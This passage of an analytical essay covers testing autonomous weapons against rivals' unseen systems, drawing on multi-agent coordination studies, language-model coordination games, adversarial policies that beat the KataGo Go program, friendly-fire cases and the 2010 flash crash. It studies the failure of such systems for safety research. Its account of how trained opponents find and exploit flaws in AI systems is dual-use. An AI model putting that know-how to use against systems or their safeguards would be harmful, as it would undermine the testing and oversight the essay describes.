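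The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the encounters that will occur in service. Running identical software through an identical scene 30,000 times may produce the same result every time. The trials have to vary in the ways that real encounters vary, and the testers may not know what those ways are.

Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the weapons meet. CNAS reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the coalition had 60 Patriot batteries in the field while its aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Two of the 11 targets the batteries engaged were friendly aircraft, and army investigators found that rate of 18 per cent unacceptable. But a Pentagon advisory board estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Assuming only one million, two mistakes make a rate of 1 in 500,000. The army would have needed 1.5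 million trials without a mistake to show before the war that the rate was below that.

### The missing opponent

A state with enough money could test its own weapon a very large number of times. But it cannot test the weapon against a rival's software if it doesn't have that software, so its engineers write a stand-in based on intelligence reports, observed flights and perhaps captured wreckage. The tests then show how the weapon interacts with the stand-in, which may behave differently from the rival's software.

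A stand-in for an enemy drone can be good, because physical limits such as the drone's speed and turning circle are hard to hide, and observers will eventually notice a rule that it follows on every flight. Rules for rare situations are much harder to learn by observation. Peacetime observation also won't reveal the radar and radio settings that armed forces hold back for wartime so that an enemy cannot prepare for them.

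Engineers will probably also fill gaps in their knowledge of a foreign drone with their own design choices. If they think a drone should turn away from a tracking radar, their model of the foreign drone will turn away too. Thousands of simulated encounters will then end well, and that number will make the result look much stronger than it is.

### Proofs and what they assume

Some engineers avoid the counting problem by proving mathematically that a system can never do a certain thing. One proof can cover infinitely many cases, but it has to start from an assumption about the surroundings. In this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, the engineer proves a statement of the form "if the surroundings satisfy A, the component guarantees G".

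For the ship's air defence, such a statement might be that if no harmless aircraft turns towards the ship within ten kilometres, the defence never fires at a harmless aircraft. For the drone, it might be that if nobody fires at an unarmed aircraft for coming closer, the drone always gets home. An engineer could prove both statements, but each weapon's behaviour makes the other's assumption false.

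To join two proofs, engineers must show that each component's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption. This reasoning can fail when the guarantees depend on each other. For example, suppose each of two weapons is proven never to fire if the other never fires. Both could still fire, because each proof covers only the case where the other weapon never fires. Stronger guarantees would specify that neither weapon fires at the start, and that neither fires at any later step unless the other has already fired. These rule out a first shot, because it would violate the guarantee of whichever weapon fired it.

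A weapon cannot directly observe whether the other has fired, so it can only follow a rule about what its sensors report. One false report, like the nonexistent missile a Patriot battery detected in 2003, is enough to make the first weapon fire, and the second then fires in response to that real shot.

Combining the proofs requires only a reliable statement of how the rival's weapon is guaranteed to behave, not its source code. Rivals might be able to exchange such statements, but they do not at present.

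Learned software makes even the first step difficult. UNIDIR wrote in 2016 that nobody could produce formal proofs of how machine-learning systems behave. Researchers have since proved limited properties of small neural networks and will probably do the same for larger ones. But those proofs, too, depend on assumptions about the surroundings.

Armed forces face a related difficulty when they assemble systems of their own. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices to identify the assumptions behind each. They covered AI agents that plan and delegate tasks for headquarters staff, and excluded simple rule-based systems. One assumption behind established methods is that evidence about a system's parts also holds for the whole. This may not be true of these agents, because outputs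 that are valid separately can conflict when combined. The review draws on documents and interviews and includes no experiments of its own, so it does not show how often this happens. But if one army with access to all the code has this problem, two rival armies are unlikely to have less of it.

### Learned systems among strangers

Hammond, Chan and colleagues warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They distinguish miscoordination, in which systems with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict, in which the systems' goals differ. Encounters between weapons can involve both. Two rival patrol boats share the goal of avoiding a collision, while an attack drone and an air defence system have opposite goals.

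*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that tests of single agents cannot predict what several will do together. Experiments with games give a better idea of how large the gap is between single-agent tests and group behaviour.

Much of the evidence on miscoordination comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everybody's cards except their own and help each other with a limited number of hints. Researchers usually train Hanabi programs by self-play, in which a program practises with copies of itself. The copies develop private conventions. For example, a hint about red cards might come to mean "play your newest card". The copies score almost perfectly together but often do badly with other partners.

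According to *The Convention Gap* (2026), a 2019 study had already found that agents trained with copies of themselves failed with human partners in Overcooked, a video game about two cooks sharing a kitchen. Even a small mismatch can cause this failure. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a program that scored 240 with its own copy scored 4.6 with an unfamiliar partner. The researchers had trained the partner to expose weaknesses without simply sabotaging the game. The program's strategy relied on the two players moving around each other clockwise. Rival robot boats with different rules about which way to turn would have a similar problem.

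Large language models can reason about what a stranger is likely to think, so they might have been expected to do better. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested them on deliberately simple games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which guarantees the pair a net 5 points.

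If Bob reads the light correctly with probability q, signalling earns 20q − 10 on average, which is more than the certain 5 from removing the wall only when q is above three quarters. Without a prior agreement, strangers should expect q to be about a half, so Alice should remove the wall. Instead, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, treated the light as meaning "cat", even though it had noted that the choice was arbitrary. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "dog" as the natural meaning.

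More capable models did not reliably do better. Some small models chose the safe option while larger ones gambled, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving both players a short written principle to avoid arbitrary conventions did help in this game, but the same principle made players too cautious in games where they had to build a convention as they went along.

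Within the same month, newer models using a different method coordinated better with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models programming tools and up to two hours to write a program that would play the game. The models could test a program only against itself, but their instructions specified that it would have to play with unfamiliar partners. In one simple Overcooked kitchen, programs from ordinary self-play had scored 172 with their usual partner and 36 with a program from a separate training run. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196. In a kitchen where the players must settle on a convention during the game, self-play had scored 145 and −81, and Fable's programs scored 174 and 172. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together.

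Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi results are more useful to weapons testers because they include a truly foreign design, a bot written by hobbyists that follows human players' conventions.

| Hanabi player | With its usual partner | With a separate run of the same method | With the hobbyists' bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-belief learning, a method designed for strangers | 24.1 | 23.8 | 5.2 |
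| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions in writing | 21.8 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

The second player scores 23.8 out of 25 with unfamiliar players produced by its developer's own method, but 5.2 with the foreign bot. A developer who ran only the first test would conclude that she had solved the problem. Testers who write their own stand-ins for a rival's weapon risk the same mistake.

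These results weaken the older claim that separately developed systems cannot work together. The most capable models can now write programs that work with unfamiliar partners. The finished programs are ordinary code that runs without the language model, so in principle engineers could write a patrol boat's avoidance rules this way. But the results may not carry over fully to weapons. Weaker models did worse. The models had also learned from much of the same text, as Chirra and colleagues acknowledge, and rival states' weapons may have less in common. Most importantly, the researchers had asked for compatibility. When they asked instead for the best score with a familiar partner, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners. Military customers may well ask for something closer to this second goal.

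### Opponents who look for weaknesses

In all those games both players wanted the same result. For conflict, the best-studied case is Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. Amateurs can defeat this opponent, but it won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. One of the researchers, a good Go player, learned its strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Letting KataGo search much further ahead before each move did not remove the flaw.

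In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three attempts to repair KataGo. In the first, KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The repaired program no longer lost to the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker beat it in 91 per cent of games. Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker still won 81 per cent of games, using less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defender. Finally, they trained a program with a different kind of neural network, which lost 78 per cent of games against an attacker.

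Defenders could fairly easily protect against any attack they already knew, but the next attack beat them. Similarly, a weapon that has passed tests against every known opponent may still lose badly to one designed later.

Ordinary contests do not reveal this kind of weakness either. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a digital card game, compared agents that were closely matched when they played each other. Against opponents trained specifically to beat them, their results differed by 28 points. The researchers trained only one such opponent per agent, so the exact figure may change if the training is repeated.

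The Go attackers could consult the program they were attacking as often as they liked, which a military enemy usually cannot do. The secrecy that prevents rivals from testing their weapons together also prevents them from practising against each other's weapons in this way. The Go results are also a poor guide to accidental encounters, in which nobody is looking for a flaw. KataGo had played enormous numbers of games before anyone found this flaw, and they found it by searching. The experiments with unfamiliar partners are the closer comparison for accidents.

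### Limits, simulations and exercises

A designer can sometimes limit the results of an encounter without predicting it. A gun with a range of two kilometres will not hit a ship three kilometres away, whatever it meets. A loitering munition that flies at 50 metres a second for 20 minutes cannot strike more than 60 kilometres from its launcher, and it can strike only once. These limits hold against every opponent, including secret ones, so the number of possible pairs does not matter.

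For simple rule-based weapons, engineers can list every case. Suppose the ship's decision to fire depends on three yes-or-no questions: is the aircraft unknown, is it within ten kilometres, and has it turned towards the ship? There are eight combinations of answers, and the defence fires only when all three are yes. Without seeing another country's code, a reviewer could ask which harmless aircraft might meet those conditions, and might well think of one flown by a lost pilot or a drone approaching for a closer look. CNAS accepts that the risks of extremely simple weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled settings.

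Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about much more complicated software. They find that broad claims that a system is safe lack support, but that narrower claims can still be supported if the test methods mature, for example that the system stays within a defined mission or that a separate program blocks certain actions. They also want such evidence to have an expiry condition and a named owner. Narrow claims leave a lot open, since a munition that certainly stays within 60 kilometres can still destroy a neutral country's radar 40 kilometres away.

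Simulation deals well with large numbers and rare events. Testing each of the 10,875 pairs of versions 30,000 times takes about 326 million trials. If each trial took one processor a minute, 10,000 processors would finish in 23 days. A large state could easily afford this, but it would still have to write the foreign software itself.

The Geneva group's draft text mentions "realistic simulations" as a way of testing. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement the campaign coalition delivered to the group on 4 March, objects that simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, which always respond to the same input in the same way. It argues that more complex systems could not be reliably tested this way.

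The objection is partly right, since simulations are certainly more trustworthy for weapons with few inputs and fixed rules. But the lack of an opponent in the simulation is a bigger problem than randomness, which testers can measure by running the system many times and counting the results. A missing opponent also affects tests of simple weapons, because even a deterministic ship's defence system will pass every simulation that contains only airliners.

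Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, similarly criticize an earlier draft for placing too much confidence in testing. They list ways a learned system might pass its tests and then misbehave, but their examples are invented scenarios, and they give no measurements of how often weapons do this.

In opposing-team exercises, people play the enemy and try to surprise the weapon's operators. This partly makes up for the missing opponent because the team need not think like the designers. Software can also play the enemy. While writing its game programs, Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote alternative partners to test them against. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds were in effect a long exercise of this kind, and they helped somewhat. When the defending program searched further ahead before each move, the fresh attacker that had won 81 per cent of games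 won only 4 per cent, though another attacker still beat it fairly often. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which suggests that an army serious about such exercises should spend most of the money on the opposing team.

Exercises help only if somebody acts on the results. CNAS notes that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training before the 2003 war.

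### Can a disciplined organisation prevent the accidents?

Air traffic controllers and the crews of aircraft carriers work with dangerous, complicated systems every day and have remarkably few accidents. According to high-reliability theory, which grew out of studies of such organisations, this is because they put safety first, train constantly, add back-ups, let junior staff respond to surprises, and treat small errors as warnings.

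Perrow's normal-accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable, contradicts nearly all of this. UNIDIR compares the two theories, following the political scientist Scott Sagan. In Perrow's theory, safety always competes with other aims, and back-ups cause accidents by making a system harder to understand. Organisations also cannot train for events that nobody has imagined, and they learn badly from failure because people protect themselves when they report it.

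The US Navy's submarine safety record is strong evidence for the optimists. Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. The last was the *Thresher*, which sank with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe joint failed and let in the sea. The navy then created SUBSAFE, a programme that requires builders to document the material, workmanship and inspection of every part that keeps water out or helps a flooded boat to surface. Auditors check the records. Since then the navy has lost one submarine, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 20.

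Better technology must account for some of that improvement. Still, the theory that accidents are inevitable "over a long enough time" is hard to refute with any record, and in practice it matters a great deal whether the wait is three years or more than sixty. SUBSAFE also provides assurance only that a submarine will keep the water out and be able to surface, not that it will succeed in its mission.

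Aegis, the combat system that connects the radars, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, is a closer comparison because it is a weapon. It can fire automatically, but crews decide beforehand what it may engage by itself, rehearse those rules, and can stop it from firing. Its long service with few disasters owes much to that discipline. Yet in 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived.

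SUBSAFE's engineers deal with a danger whose properties are known and stable, and they can look up the pressure at any depth. Aegis crews face opponents who hide their intentions and can conceal how their systems work or change the software. Both shootdowns happened during combat operations, when the crews had little time and incomplete information. UNIDIR also doubts that a culture of reliability among operators will be enough once weapons act largely without them, since the theory relies on experienced people who notice small problems early.

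High-reliability theory is probably right about what one organisation can achieve with its own weapon. But an encounter involves two organisations, and neither can inspect, train or correct the other, so even learning from near misses becomes difficult. Suppose the patrol drone turns towards the ship, photographs it, and leaves a second before the air defence would have fired. The ship's crew records a brief contact with an unknown aircraft, while the drone's owners record a successful flight and may send it closer next time.

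## What has happened when automated systems have met in practice?

Most public accounts of automated military systems meeting come from accidents inside one armed force or alliance, where investigators could question both sides. In some, one machine failed and another was merely in its way, while in others one machine reacted to something the other had done. A feedback loop further requires each machine to react to the other's reactions, and the best-documented example comes from a financial market.

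### An automatic gun and a cloud of decoys

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, Iraqi forces ashore fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the American battleship *Missouri*, which was shelling Iraqi positions. The battleship launched flares and chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that gives a missile's radar something else to aim at. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* says these decoys confused the missile's guidance. The missile passed close behind the *Missouri*, and the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot it down.

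The American frigate *Jarrett*, two to three miles from the battleship *Missouri*, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun fired a quick burst at some of the *Missouri*'s chaff, and a few rounds carried on to the battleship. The *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that about four hit, according to the US Defense Department's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, published on GulfLINK. One went through thin metal and across a guest cabin. The others bounced off, and there were no casualties.

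The Defense Department places the burst during the Silkworm attack. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later the same day, after the *Gloucester* had left. In that version, Iraqi troops blew up an oil well, and the crew of another British destroyer saw the smoke and warned that a missile was probably coming. The *Missouri* launched chaff again, which fell between the two American ships, and the *Jarrett*'s gun locked on to it. If this version is right, there was no missile, and the *Missouri* was damaged because of a false alarm. In both versions, the gun was in automatic mode and locked on to chaff.

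The Defense Department writes that the gun "malfunctioned" but does not explain why. The gun may instead have worked as designed. Phalanx is built to shoot at approaching objects that show up on its radar, and chaff is meant to look solid on radar. The *Missouri*'s crew meant the chaff to decoy an Iraqi missile, but it also reflected the *Jarrett*'s radar beam. The gun's software may have had a filter for chaff that failed, or it may have had no adequate filter. Either way, the gun would not have fired without the chaff, so this was an interaction between two systems. It went in only one direction, because the *Missouri* did not fire back.

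The *Jarrett*'s crew could have prevented the burst by taking the gun out of automatic mode before the chaff went up. But crews use that mode because they may have only seconds to respond to a real missile. In that mode, a quick burst is over before anyone can stop it. It would have been easier to require ships to warn each other before launching decoys, and one navy can impose that rule on its own ships.

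The case is on record in this form partly by luck, because the Defense Department was tracing veterans who might have come into contact with depleted uranium, a metal in some American ammunition. It never confirmed that these rounds contained any.

### Patriot in Iraq

The American Patriot system was involved in three friendly-fire accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its software tracks and classifies objects in the sky. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically.

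Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait while a nearby Patriot crew watched for ballistic missiles. The Patriot's software matched the aircraft's flight profile to that of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The battery queried the aircraft's identification system (IFF) and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Both men in the Tornado died. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, three minutes passed between classification and impact.

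The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry. It concluded that the Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence, and it found a long list of contributory factors, including these:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were therefore very broad. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
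- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had they waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know.
- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.
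- The published route back to the base took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

(The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, but it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. A person decided to fire.)

The Register (2004) reported an official description of the American troops as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. According to the inquiry's own, more careful summary, the crew were fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than to spot false alarms. A more experienced crew with the same training might well have fired too.

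The Tornado had a broken part, but the fault killed two people only because of how the two systems' designs interacted. Patriot's software counted the lack of an IFF reply as evidence that an object was hostile, and the Tornado's IFF could fail without warning the crew. Each design was tolerable by itself. An air defence system has to treat a missing reply with some suspicion, and an unreported power failure is a nuisance when nobody is aiming at the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the findings, called for a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and for a controller to check each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

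Soon afterwards the American F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the Patriot radar that had locked on to him. The other Patriot crew had mistaken the Tornado for this type of missile. Of the Patriot cases, this is the closest to a true encounter, because each side reacted to the other. If the battery had detected the missile in time, its crew could have shot back in self-defence. Each side would then have correctly believed, on good evidence, that the other was attacking.

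On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In Scharre's account, radar interference had probably created a false missile track, and officers responded by ordering the crew to ready the launchers in case they were needed. The system was in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and White's aircraft was in the way. The battery was not reacting to anything White had done, so any interaction was among the American army's own radars.

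The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a "substantial success" for shooting down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. But it also found that "the operating protocol was largely automatic", as MIT Technology Review reported, and that crews had learned to trust the software. The board thought this design would suit heavy missile attacks.

How far a crew should trust a classifier's alarms depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky, which the classifier's designers do not control. Iraq did not mount heavy missile attacks. Suppose Patriot's software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over the coalition's 41,000 sorties, it would have raised about four false alarms, against the eight or nine real missiles that Patriot shot down, so roughly a third of its alarms would have been false. In a war with the same number of sorties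 but 900 missiles, less than one per cent of the alarms would have been false, and a crew that trusted them would nearly always have been correct. The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, but the effect does not depend on it.

### Two drone boats off California

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off California to demonstrate its leading autonomous drone boats, including two from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Reuters reported that August that one of the two stalled and, while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, the other ran into its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of one boat adrift as the other approaches at high speed, hits a wave and rides up. In a separate test some weeks earlier, the captain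 of a support boat ended up in the water.

The crash involved two designs from rival firms, but it did not happen because their rules combined badly, as they do in the example of two robot boats that keep turning into each other's path. One boat had stalled and was not reacting to anything, and the other, for whatever reason, did not avoid it. The moving boat would presumably also have hit a drifting log or a fishing boat with a dead engine. Staff were on hand and knew that a boat was in trouble, but they did not stop the other one in time.

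It is still a discouraging lesson about testing. The navy had both boats in one exercise, with its own officials watching, and wanted them to work side by side, whereas rival navies would start with none of these advantages.

### The wars of 2024 to 2026

Two more cases of mistaken identity among friendly forces occurred in the Red Sea. In February 2024 a German frigate fired two missiles at an American MQ-9, a remotely piloted drone, and both missed, as Sprenger reported in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (2024). That December the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American fighters between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., according to the Navy's investigation, which Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes. One missile hit, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target and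 fell into the sea. The crew had also targeted a third fighter as a possible threat but did not fire at it.

The first clear warning came from outside the cruiser. A legal officer elsewhere in the group of ships saw friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as a cruise missile. Soon afterwards, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." People aboard a target are an informal safeguard that uncrewed systems remove. An autonomous aircraft can send such a message only if its makers have provided for one, on a channel the attacker is listening to.

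Friendly fire has continued in the war with Iran. Abraham, in *Iran war*, counted four American fighter jets lost to apparent friendly fire by early December 2026. One pilot survived a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident, and about a month later a surface-to-air missile shot him down over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*. On 4 December an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. The military blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). That phrase could describe a pilot's error, a software error or both, so these losses are evidence that identification still fails, but not yet evidence about automation.

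Opposing uncrewed systems now meet routinely over Ukraine, often with the result that one side intended. *British-Ukrainian interceptor 'Griffen' successfully intercepts Russian kamikaze drone* (2026), a press announcement published in sUAS News in July, reported that the Griffen, a jet-powered interceptor drone, had shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone for the first time. Its makers designed it in response to new jet-powered Russian drones that fly more than twice as fast as the older propeller models. Ruitenberg's *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (2026) reported that trials of interceptors a month earlier had mixed results, and that an officer judged drones to be "a couple of steps ahead" of the countermeasures.

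A basic Shahed flies a route that its crew programmed before launch, so it does not react to the interceptor. Instead, people on each side adapt their weapons in response to the other's. Russia made its drones faster, and engineers on the other side then designed a faster interceptor, a process that gave everyone time to think. This feedback loop would become much quicker if the drones themselves detected interceptors and responded, which attackers have an obvious reason to want.

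Drones also end up in places where no one meant to send them. In December 2025 Turkey, which is not a party to the war across the Black Sea, shot down a stray drone. Its forces had previously dealt with uncrewed boats and drifting mines from across the sea, according to Yaylali (2025), in *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone*. Straying is a likely way for a weapon to meet a defence that its designers never considered.

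Drone losses caused by a force's own jamming are harder to establish. A pilot whose screen goes blank usually cannot tell whether the cause was friendly jamming, enemy jamming or a fault in the drone. Unless the jamming unit kept a log and somebody compared it with the pilot's, the records show only that the drone was lost.

### Why the military record looks the way it does

None of these military cases is a runaway exchange between opposing autonomous weapons, so they are not evidence that such exchanges already happen. In several of them a person decided to fire, and only the F-16 and the Patriot radar came close to reacting to each other in turn.

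The record is unlikely to contain many accidents caused by enemies' automated systems interacting, because neither side has the other's data or much reason to ask for it. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witnesses from both countries, and it said its account would have been much less accurate without the US Army's help. Defenders who shoot down an enemy drone count it as a success. If the drone had approached only because their radar locked on to it, they would probably never find out, and the incident would pass for ordinary combat.

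The lack of a runaway exchange among the known cases is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. It is somewhat better evidence that no large one has occurred, because a clash that emptied every launcher along a front would be hard to hide. There have also been few opportunities so far, because few weapons in service both act without people and react to each other.

### Five minutes on 6 May 2010

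Financial exchanges record every order, so investigators can reconstruct an encounter between automated systems with separate owners almost second by second. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Traders now call this the flash crash, and the term "flash war" is modelled on it. Staff of the two responsible regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their main findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

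The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous that afternoon. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

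*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) quotes the regulators' summary to explain what went wrong. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon sold them again, often to each other. That raised the trading volume, and the selling program sold faster because volume was its only guide.

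| Time (p.m.) | What happened in the E-Mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| Before 2:41 | High-frequency traders build up a holding of about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | They sell about 2,000 of these, but trade nearly 140,000 contracts in the process |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds and end up with only about 200 more than before |
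| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers stop all E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies, and soon it begins to rise |

Between 2:41 and the pause, the E-Mini lost more than 5 per cent. In the three minutes to 2:44, high-frequency traders traded about 70 contracts for every one they cut from their holdings. Buyers were running out, but the high trading volume made them appear plentiful.

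A little arithmetic shows how the loop worked. Suppose the program sells S contracts in one minute, and each of these leads to r trades in all as the fast traders pass it around. Let B be all the other trading. In the next minute the program sells

S′ = 0.09 × (B + rS)

Each contract sold in one minute therefore adds 0.09r to the sales in the next. If r is less than about 11, this multiplier is below one and sales settle at 0.09B / (1 − 0.09r). With r = 5, the program sells 1.8 times as fast as it would if it counted only the other trading. With r = 10, it sells ten times as fast. Above 11, sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The real market was more complicated, and B certainly did not stay constant, but the stability condition has the same form as Richardson's and as the one behind the $23 million book on Amazon. The fund had chosen the 9 per cent and the fast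 traders' behaviour determined r, but stability depended on the product of the two.

The same fund company had sold a similar amount before, using manual trading and several programs that did consider price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took 20 minutes. The 6 May sale lacked restraint in Richardson's sense, which here would have been a rule that slowed the selling as the price fell.

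The fast traders' programs did not behave unusually either. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual transactions for that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. This is uncomfortable for anyone who builds automated systems, because programs that had traded in the same way on the days before helped to produce a crash once a different program was selling.

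The disturbance spread from the E-Mini to individual shares. Many automated traders paused or withdrew because prices looked wrong. This was prudent for each of them, but it left almost no buyers. The regulators counted more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The five-second pause was long enough to matter because the loop depended on trading volume, and there was none during the pause. Buyers had time to notice that the price was low, and no news explained such a sudden drop. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, official advisers concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news were moving the market. A pause gives people a chance to see that there is no reason to sell, but if there is a reason, they will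 use the time to get ready to sell.

### How often do very fast disturbances happen?

One crash is not enough to show whether such loops are common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for smaller crashes and spikes. They counted an event when a price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, an average of a dozen or more per trading day.

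Johnson and colleagues also found that events lasting longer than about a second followed a statistical pattern familiar from slower price movements, while shorter ones did not. For crashes, the pattern changed at about 650 milliseconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that the king is in trouble. They concluded that people no longer take part on timescales shorter than this, and the market enters an "all-machine phase".

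Their explanation is crowding. Very fast programs must be simple, so they can use only a few recent price movements. In the model, programs that remember the last m ups and downs have 2^(m+1) strategies to choose from, or 16 when m = 3. If 160 programs share 16 strategies, ten on average follow each one, and programs with the same strategy buy or sell together. Price swings then grow in proportion to the number of programs, so doubling the programs doubles the swings. When there are many more strategies than programs, the programs' trades largely cancel out, and doubling the programs makes the swings only about 1.4 times as large.

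*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) offers a more ordinary explanation. It studied 100 heavily traded American shares under nearly the same definition and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from a single day's trading in American Airlines, which had 444 events as traders who had bet against shares rushed to buy them back.

In their view most events occur because few people are offering to buy or sell. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the events began, and the largest jumps tended to involve little trading. Most events came just after the main session opened in the morning or after it closed in the afternoon. When offers are scarce, as they are at those times, one large order can move the price a long way, whether a person or a program places it. The group's earlier work had found that 60 per cent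 of the events in 2007 and 2008 were each caused by a single large order. Thin trading also leaves few programs to react to one another.

Henrichs and colleagues probably have the better explanation for most of these events, because it fits what happened both before and after the price moved. They do not rule out other causes, and Johnson and colleagues had acknowledged that settling the matter might require data on who made each trade. But not all of the 18,520 events were cases of machines setting each other off. Share prices and missiles can both move faster than people can react without any feedback loop between machines.

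### Markets and battlefields

Trading firms, like armed forces, build their systems in secret, gain by reacting before their rivals, and depend on signals that others can fake. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over large E-Mini orders that he never meant to be filled, including some on the day of the flash crash. He later pleaded guilty. His orders served much the same purpose as a ship's decoys. The crash is therefore good evidence that automated systems can form a harmful loop even when each is sensible enough on its own, and that people watching them on ordinary days may not see it coming.

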